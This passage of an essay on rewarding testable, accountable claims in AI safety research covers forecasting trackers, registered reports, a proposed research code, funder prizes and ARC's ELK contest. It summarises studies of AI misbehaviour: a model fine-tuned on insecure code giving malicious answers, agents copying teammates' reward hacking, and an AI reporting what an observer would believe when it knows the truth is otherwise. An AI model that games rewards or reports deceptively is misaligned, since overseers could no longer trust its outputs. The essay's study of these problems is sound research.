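A fuller check would take every post that reached 100 karma, have coders extract its predictions without knowing whether it won, and compare how often winners' and losers' predictions came true. One year of posts would not be enough. If one post in five makes a prediction that coders can check, 2024 supplies about 10 winners and 63 losers. If half of all predictions came true, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 48 percentage points or more. Pooling seven years of similar size would lower that minimum to about 18 points.

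### Giving good forecasters more standing

Some LessWrong users would go further and base influence on forecasting accuracy. One suggested that correct forecasts should earn karma, so that the front page would show what the best predictors want to see. Others have proposed badges for accurate forecasters or an annual competition. Scott Alexander already does something similar on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *Open Thread 419*, he told readers that his forecasting contest gave them a reason to trust the winner's writing on geopolitics, and offered to profile or promote the next four finishers. A bot came ninth out of 2,975 entrants, so a forum that awarded votes for accurate forecasts would need a rule about bots.

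Critics often object that a correct forecast without an explanation teaches little. One argued that if Einstein had announced how far starlight would bend but kept his theory to himself, nobody would have learned much, and probably nobody would have gone to photograph the eclipse. This objection seems right. A forum that rewarded only accuracy would lose many of its most useful posts, including most of those in mathematics and philosophy.

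Skill at forecasting some kinds of events may also fail to transfer to others. Someone in 1400 who was good at predicting wars and famines would not necessarily have foreseen the industrial revolution, and superforecasters have had similar trouble forecasting AI. Public scores can also make people reluctant to update. Christiano has warned that people will change their minds too slowly if a community publicises and judges every change. For example, a forecaster whose estimate has jumped from 20% to 60% might announce 35% to avoid looking erratic.

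These are good reasons not to make accuracy the only source of standing, but they don't justify ignoring it, as karma largely does now. A visible badge for accurate forecasters, with no extra votes attached, would inform readers without silencing people who explain well but forecast badly.

### Scores that outsiders can check

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following one. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions keep their original wording, and each grade comes with a published reason.

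They also grade their own forecasts. Their success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, only two were hits and five were partial. One of the five was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. The authors graded it as partial because the elections hadn't happened yet, but they also included it in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*.

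A forecast with a deadline can count as a miss even if later events seem to bear it out. The authors defend this strict rule on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would openly become part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It didn't, and they recorded a miss. By 2022, chips were at the centre of American export controls, so without the deadline they could now present the same prediction as a success.

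Newer trackers grade other people's statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 forecasts by September 2026 and settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. AI Prophecy Index (2025) follows 56 predictions by Cotra, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the researcher Carl Shulman.

Graders who choose the criteria afterwards can change what somebody is judged to have predicted. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marked this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't measure how well the machines read scans. More strangely, the ledger gave its one hit to Yudkowsky for predicting the Mathematical Olympiad gold, which he had thought only about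 16% likely.

AI Prophecy Index uses AI to help with its assessments and warns readers to check the sources, which they should do because the assessments contain errors. It says that the AI that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had to solve all six problems, but the winning models solved five. It also confirms Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion a year in AI revenue by adding up all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

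### How selection distorts a score

AI Forecast Ledger aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Suppose, for example, that 30% of all AI forecasts are sensational and come true 10% of the time, while the rest are modest and come true 60% of the time. The overall success rate is then 45%. A tracker that logs nine sensational forecasts for every modest one will report 15%, even if it grades every forecast correctly.

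Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* is an extreme example of this because it includes only failures. One came from Transformer's own editor, who complained that AI safety advocates lose every major policy fight. The next day, the Senate struck out a proposed ban on AI regulation. That one failure isn't enough to estimate his accuracy, just as a page of successes isn't enough to judge the State of AI Report.

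Leaving vague statements out of a score distorts it. AI Prophecy Index gives a verdict only when the public record is specific enough, and counts only resolved predictions in its hit rate. That is reasonable, but a pundit who makes one safe, precise forecast and 20 vague ones can have a perfect record. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests scoring a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings. A claim that came true on half of those meanings would earn 0.5. In the earlier model, vague work was the better choice whenever it earned more than 0.40, so in that case the rule would reward vagueness. A tracker could instead give vague claims no credit and publish the share of each person's statements that were too vague to grade.

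A forecast that something will happen by 2027 can succeed early, but it can't fail until 2027 is over. AI Prophecy Index already lists as confirmed a forecast that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by about 2027, while Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by about the same date remains open. A hit rate calculated before the deadlines pass will therefore be too high.

Easy forecasts raise the hit rate most reliably of all. The State of AI Report's list of successes includes a prediction that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. Its authors recognise the problem, and say that someone who always predicted nothing unusual would score well and tell readers nothing. A made-up pair of forecasters shows how badly this can mislead. Each publishes ten forecasts, and we know how likely readers thought each event was beforehand:

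| | Cautious forecaster | Informative forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' probability for each event | 90% | 10% |
| Forecaster's probability | 90% | 40% |
| Events that happened | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% |
| Improvement on the readers' own forecasts | 0 bits | 4.5 bits |

The cautious forecaster had a much higher hit rate but told readers only what they already believed. The informative forecaster gained 2 bits, or log₂(0.40 ÷ 0.10), for each event that happened and lost about 0.58 bits for each of the six that didn't. Overall, the informative forecaster gave the actual results about 22 times the probability that readers did.

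To measure how much credit a correct prediction deserves, a scorekeeper has to record in advance both the forecaster's probability and a baseline, such as a market price or the average answer in a survey. The State of AI Report gives neither, so nobody can tell how much credit its 33 correct predictions deserve.

It also helps if forecasters don't choose their own questions. In December 2024, Cotra answered a fixed set of 11 questions in a survey by the forecasting group Sage, and Planned Obsolescence published her results a year later. She had slightly overestimated AI's benchmark performance and greatly underestimated its revenue. Because the set was fixed, she couldn't leave out the revenue question. Forethought adds that trackers should record who deletes old statements and who says anything interesting, since scoring accuracy alone would encourage people to delete their mistakes and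 stick to uninteresting claims.

### Choosing a device

The right rule for a forum depends on which behaviour the forum lacks and how much work its members are willing to do. The effort estimates here are rough.

| Behaviour wanted | Device | Effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People claim only what they believe | Offers to bet | Minutes per offer | Undated claims escape |
| Authors say what would refute them | A status line that names an observation and a date | Minutes per post | Authors can pick an easy test |
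| Readers reward good arguments they reject | Separate agreement votes | One change to the software | Does nothing for testability |
| Readers commit themselves in advance | Embedded predictions | Seconds per forecast, then hours to resolve them | Often nobody resolves them |
| People go back to old claims | An annual review with a check on accuracy | Perhaps 100 hours a year | Covers only what can be known in a year or two |
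| Readers learn whose forecasts to trust | A scoreboard with fixed questions and a baseline | Continuous work | Favours topics that are easy to score |

A forum with no budget should probably start with the status line, because even authors who would otherwise never name a date would have to fill it in. If people already make plenty of forecasts, as they do on LessWrong, paying someone to resolve them would achieve more than adding another way to collect them.

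LessWrong could also add an accuracy check to its review without much more work. If two coders each spent an hour on each of the 50 winning posts, the check would take 100 hours in total. Raemon already asks every voter to spend about half an hour on nominations, which would come to roughly 180 hours if all 363 voters in the latest review did so. The coders should also check a random sample of popular posts that lost, because checking only the winners can't show whether the voters chose well. Most posts about superintelligence will contain nothing coders can check after a year, so the coders should record when each one could first be tested and return to it then.

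## Choosing publication and funding rules

Journals and funders have more influence than forum karma over who can afford to keep doing research, and they can set their terms before the work starts. If researchers know that a failed prediction will still count as good work, they have much less reason to avoid making predictions.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

Most journals judge a finished paper, and editors prefer clear, positive findings. This tempts researchers to leave out experiments that failed, or to rewrite a hypothesis so that it seems to have predicted what they found. Registered reports remove much of the temptation. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe how they work:

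1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers suggest changes.
2. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
3. The authors lodge the plan in a repository and carry out the study.
4. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions. They may not reopen the argument about whether the hypothesis was worth testing.

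Authors can still report unplanned analyses if they label them. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals should judge research by its procedures alone. The European Journal of Parapsychology published registered reports for 17 years, starting in 1976, but mainstream scientists didn't notice. Psychology journals took up the format in 2013, and 295 journals offered it by the time Chambers and Tzavella wrote.

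*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, using the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be a full record of what researchers tried. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, even researchers whose hypotheses are always true would find support only 80% of the time. With that same 80% chance and a 5% false positive rate, we would expect a rate of 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05).

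Registered reports may not account for all of this difference. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. But other evidence also favours registered reports. Researchers who reran the analyses of 35 registered reports reproduced the results of 57%, compared with 31% in an earlier check of ordinary articles. In an experiment, 353 scientists rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and about as creative.

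Preregistration seems to have less effect without a journal's promise to publish. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, they found no clear difference in the share of positive results or the size of the effects. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and their authors more often calculated how many participants they needed. The promise to publish may therefore matter more than the plan. But registered reports also get expert criticism before the study begins, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of that criticism from the effect of the promise.

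A journal that has made this promise publishes failed predictions as well as successful ones, which removes much of the advantage that vague work had in the earlier credit model. Reviewers also see the hypothesis before anyone knows which reading of it will be convenient. If a reviewer makes the authors define "deceptive" at that stage, theory stretching and post-hoc precision become much harder.

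The main obstacle in AI safety is how quickly models are replaced. Anthropic's risk report in August 2026 covered Mythos 5, and the company released Mythos 5.2 in November. A journal that takes several months to review a plan could approve an experiment on a model that hardly anyone still uses. Some journals instead offer results-blind review, where authors finish the study first and reviewers judge it without seeing the results. That avoids the delay, but authors who have seen their data can adjust the hypothesis to fit.

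### AI researchers who committed themselves in advance

Some AI safety researchers have recorded expectations about a result before releasing it, without a journal's help. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Before releasing this result, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the real findings as very surprising.

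Mixing real and imaginary findings prevents respondents from using hindsight, because they don't know which findings are real. Some readers later took the result as a warning that a small change in training can corrupt a whole model. Others saw it as good news, because a model's good behaviors might be linked in the same way. To help settle that argument, a survey would have to group respondents by their views on AI risk and ask them for probabilities.

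*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents, on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

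Preregistration is particularly useful with this many experiments. If agents had no influence on each other, 17 independent experiments with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a researcher could publish only that one. With a public list of all 17, readers can see whether any are missing. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat is too large to be a false alarm, so preregistration matters more for the subtler findings, such as the finding that rejecting the cheat gave little protection. Without a plan published in advance, a researcher could have presented almost any result on that question as the expected one.

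### A code for the whole field

Navaie proposes a code that would make practices like these compulsory for important safety claims. The code has eight principles, and a coder scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each.

| Principle | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Releasing enough code and data for others to examine the work, or explaining what is missing and who can see it |
| Full reporting | Reporting failures, funding and privileged access, and providing a way to correct errors |
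| Proportionate claims | Measurable criteria for success and at least one check of robustness |
| Independent verification | A replication or attack by another team, or a release designed to let others attempt one |
| Care of materials | Permanent, numbered versions of code and data |
| Red-teaming | Systematic attempts to make the system fail, with successes and failures both reported |
| Accounting for uncertainty | A list of assumptions and known unknowns, and of findings that would refute the claim |
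| Relevance to decisions | A statement of what the result does and does not imply for people who must act on it |

The seventh principle comes closest to requiring a testable claim, though it doesn't require a date. In Navaie's list of principles, the eighth is "epistemic hygiene", which includes appointing devil's advocates and labelling conjecture, but the scoring guide replaces this with relevance to decisions, so a paper could satisfy one version and fail the other.

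The requirements for a claim depend on how people use it. Someone proposing an early theory only has to label conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. When people use a claim to justify releasing a model or adopting a policy, it has to meet all eight principles. That would apply both to "if anyone builds it, everyone will die" when used to argue for a worldwide halt and to a company's "low" risk rating when used to argue for releasing its model. But an author could call a claim exploratory to avoid the stricter requirements, and leave campaigners or executives to act on it.

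Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five simpler signs of good practice to find out how far current research falls short. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, one met the standard for openness, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

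Navaie coded only ten papers and worked alone. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would still include no such paper about 11% of the time. Papers also can't cite replications done after they were published, so the count doesn't measure how many of these claims other teams checked later. Navaie plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

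The reliability figure of 0.79 from Navaie's separate audit of eight papers also needs care, because a second person coded only three of them. In that audit, the average score for independent verification was 0.75 for papers on training with human feedback, 1 for the single papers on interpretability and robustness, and zero for the red-teaming papers. Navaie writes that the scores were near zero in every group, but that is true only of the red-teaming papers. The higher scores still don't show that outsiders verified anything, because strong checks by a paper's own team earn one point.

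The code's biggest problem is that a company adopting it alone would pay for outside checks while its competitors spent the same time and money on capabilities. To get around this, Navaie suggests that conferences could require the evidence for acceptance, regulators and government buyers could ask for it, and funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for people trying to refute prominent claims. That share of Coefficient Giving's $351 million in commitments for 2025 would be roughly $18 million to $35 million, though some of those commitments went to security and fieldbuilding.

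No one has tried the code on a whole conference or grant programme. Navaie acknowledges that it is a proposal, and that compulsory preregistration might slow research or discourage exploration. Coders can apply the code with some consistency, but they don't yet know whether high-scoring papers hold up better.

### Paying people to change a funder's mind

Funders can also publish their own beliefs and pay people to attack them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered some of the largest prizes ever for essays about AI. The Future Fund's announcement gave the fund's probabilities and said how far an essay would have to move them:

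| Question | The fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control wipe out humanity or ruin its future? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The fund also offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on a question, and the same for a standard critique of the fund's position. It promised at least six smaller prizes, worth $195,000 or more in total, even if nobody moved the estimates that far. It wanted large changes because they would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its grants. The fund said hundreds of millions of dollars could depend on the answers.

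The thresholds required more evidence to raise the estimate than to lower it. Moving it from 15% down to 3% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 to one, while moving it up to 75% takes 17 to one, so the prize was harder to win for people who thought the danger was being underestimated. That doesn't mean the terms were unfair. If a thorough review of the arguments could end only at 3% or 75%, someone who starts at 15% should expect it to end at 75% just one time in six.

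These terms are admirably specific, but they test whether an essay persuades its judges. An entrant's claim that "this will move you to 7%" has an observable result, a threshold and a judge. The essay could still be wrong, and nobody would find out before AGI arrived. The fund recognised that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake, so it planned to have a panel of superforecasters review some of the most popular entries and award extra prizes if they thought the fund had overlooked a deserving one.

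The experiment ended early when FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had written the announcement, added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor contest. It asked for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, and offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Its judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Judges gave two thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and one third for clarifying concepts. A winning essay didn't have to change anyone's estimate by a set amount.

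According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, there were 135 submissions. These essays won:

| Prize | Authors | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its alignment |
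| $37,500 | Wheaton | Deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can give a starting estimate of the risk of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe from causing extinction |
| $25,000 | Bates | Estimates of AI risk should take more account of uncertainty about each step |

The essay on markets had the most testable argument. If people expect AI to make them very rich or kill them, they have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. Rates had not risen in this way. Some readers thought it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting AGI, and Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal. Barnett replied that even obvious theories need checking against precise predictions. But he doubted the essay's argument, because excitement about AI could also make people keener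 to invest, which would push rates down. Readers could find the weak step because the essay contained a specific prediction about interest rates.

Bates's essay shows that an exact calculation can still be hard to test, since nobody could check its final figure against an outcome. Bates combined survey answers using the geometric mean of the odds. When most estimates are low, a few high ones raise this figure less than they raise an ordinary average. If nine people put the danger at 1% and one puts it at 90%, the ordinary average is 9.9%, but the geometric method gives about 2%. Readers disagreed about which method was right. One defended the geometric method because it has performed better on past forecasting questions, but thought the essay made a worse mistake in treating the steps towards catastrophe as independent.

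The contest did not change Open Philanthropy's views much. When a reader asked how far they had moved, Schukraft answered that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. The rules had promised to reward changes in estimates, and another reader asked which estimates had changed and why. Open Philanthropy could have answered by having each judge record a probability before and after reading each finalist. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell which winning entries changed the judges' estimates, or by how much.

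### A prize for surviving counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, found a way to test theoretical ideas before superintelligence exists. It offered a prize for work on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and thieves steal it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and its owners want a training method that makes it say so. But during training, an AI that says what someone watching the screen would believe can earn the same reward as an honest one.

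In early 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed training methods. The judges would try to think of any situation, however unlikely, in which a method would produce clearly bad answers even though the AI knew better. A theorist's claim could therefore be refuted within days, without an experiment. The judges might miss a counterexample, so surviving the test doesn't prove that a method works, but a vague proposal can't easily pass because nobody can tell what the method would do.

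The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC considered 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and paid out $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, and said he hadn't come up with anything he would be excited about as real progress on alignment. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

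ARC's contest failed to solve ELK. Nobody won more than $20,000 of the possible $50,000, and ARC kept working on the problem afterwards. But the contest drew many proposals that could be refuted, and it paid many people whose ideas fell short. About 28% of the proposals earned something, compared with six of the 135 entries in Open Philanthropy's contest. That difference matters to beginners, who can't afford to work for months on a precise idea and get nothing. Registered reports remove much of this risk, which contests generally leave with the researcher.

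### Do people write what funders believe?

A contest judged by a funder's staff could easily reward agreement with the judges. Open Philanthropy kept its panel anonymous so that entrants wouldn't aim at one person's beliefs. But it published the panel's range of estimates and said that its reports broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants knew roughly what the judges thought.

The judges don't seem to have rewarded entries for agreeing with them. Schukraft said the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, which didn't surprise him because the contest was meant to attract challenges. The Future Fund had acknowledged the opposite danger, that its prizes might encourage people to hold views different from its own. It thought this was hard to avoid, but noted that people who shared its views could still win $200,000 for a standard reference.

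Zach Stein-Perlman had a different worry about Open Philanthropy's results. He thought several of the winning essays were weak, and feared that people would add them to reading lists because a high-status funder had chosen them. Someone replied that this was a complaint about readers who defer too much, since the judges had said they didn't endorse every conclusion. Both can be right, because a funder can bring an essay wide attention without endorsing its conclusions.

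Funders also influence what people write by supplying the numbers others start from. Beckstead wrote that he relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports because they were good and he knew them well. He named five earlier works that would have deserved the Future Fund's prize for a standard reference, and Open Philanthropy staff had written three of them. The best known was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and put its arrival around 2050.

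Yudkowsky has been scathing about people who accepted that date. By his own summary, he told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false and that, if she insisted on a direction, her dates were too late. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's own writing had implied a date of about 2028 to 2030 without quite stating it. If AI capable of destroying humanity comes after 2037, the critic argued, Cotra's explicit forecast will have been better than his implied one. The critic also gave her some credit for resisting others who had predicted AGI too early.

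The dispute over whether Open Philanthropy's numbers were right can't show whether money made people repeat them. Researchers may have cited Cotra's report because it was the most detailed one available. A funder could look for the influence of its money by using its own records to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups held similar views when they applied, but the winners' later writing moved closer to the funder's estimates, that would be good evidence of influence. This comparison would miss any effect of the funder's beliefs on who applies.

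### Grants for forecasting

The work that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views came from outside the contest. It was a tournament on existential risks, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the eight-week search for cruxes. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for the tournament. It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended grants totaling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. That is $2.1 million a year, more than nine times the contest's prize money.

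A grant like this pays people to write questions and collect probabilities before anyone knows the answers. Unlike an essay prize, it can also pay someone to score the forecasts years later, so it is a better way to find out who was right, at least about questions that resolve in time. The institute has said it wants to connect forecasts more closely to policy decisions. A simple way for a funder to do this would be to state in advance that it will spend more on a problem if a particular forecast rises above 30% and less if it falls below 10%, then publish what it did.

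### When the target becomes the work

Rewarding measurable results encourages people to choose whatever is easiest to improve. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many AI models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general ability, and found that the two were closely correlated for many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore make its models more capable in the usual way and present the improvement as progress on safety.

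Suppose a safety score normally rises by eight points when general capability rises by ten. A new model gains ten points in capability and nine in safety. Eight of those nine points are what we would expect from the gain in capability, so a funder that rewards all nine is mostly paying for capability. It would do better to calculate the expected safety score beforehand and reward only the points above it. Some dangers may shrink as models become more capable, but companies already have strong reasons to make that kind of progress.

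Laboratories can game rules about good practice too. A laboratory could publish a long list of uncertainties that leaves out the serious one, or hire a friendly red team. Navaie would discourage this with random audits and a lottery that selects some important claims for outside verification. The lottery has to select a fairly large share of claims to work. If it selects one claim in ten, a laboratory with five hollow claims has a 59% chance that none will be chosen. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the few careless laboratories that escaped detection did best.

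Strict rules could also drive out early theory. Someone thinking about a kind of AI that doesn't exist may not know what to measure, and would have to invent a date if required to give one. ARC's counterexamples suggest a gentler requirement, that authors describe at least one case, real or imaginary, in which their idea would fail, which they could do without data. Funders could give a first grant on those terms and ask for an observation and a date only when the author seeks a larger grant or wants a government to act.

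### Which rules have evidence behind them

The evidence for these rules varies a great deal, and almost none of the stronger evidence comes from AI safety.

| Rule | Evidence of effect | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | Good but not randomised: far fewer positive results in psychology | Random assignment of studies to the two formats |
| Preregistration alone | Mixed: larger samples, but no clear drop in positive results | A count of unreported experiments in AI safety |
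| Expectation surveys | None yet, only a rationale | Whether people who recorded a forecast claim less credit afterwards |
| Navaie's code | None yet, only a rationale | Whether high-scoring papers survive replication more often |
| Prizes for changing a funder's mind | Weak: many entries, little reported change | Judges' probabilities before and after reading |
| Prizes for surviving counterexamples | Some: many refutable proposals in a short time | Whether later researchers used the ideas |
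| Forecasting grants | They produce forecasts that people can score, but may not change decisions | Funding decisions tied to forecasts in advance |

A funder of AI safety research could test the most promising rule on its own grants. It might randomly choose half of 100 projects it has already decided to support. Researchers in that half would name a result that would count against their main claim, and the funder would promise that finding it would not hurt their chances of renewal. The other half would receive ordinary grants. After two years, coders who didn't know which group each project was in would count how many projects in each group had published a testable main claim and how many had reported a failed prediction. With 50 projects in each group, the funder could reliably detect a difference of about 28 percentage points, which is a little over half the 52-point gap between registered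 reports and ordinary psychology papers.
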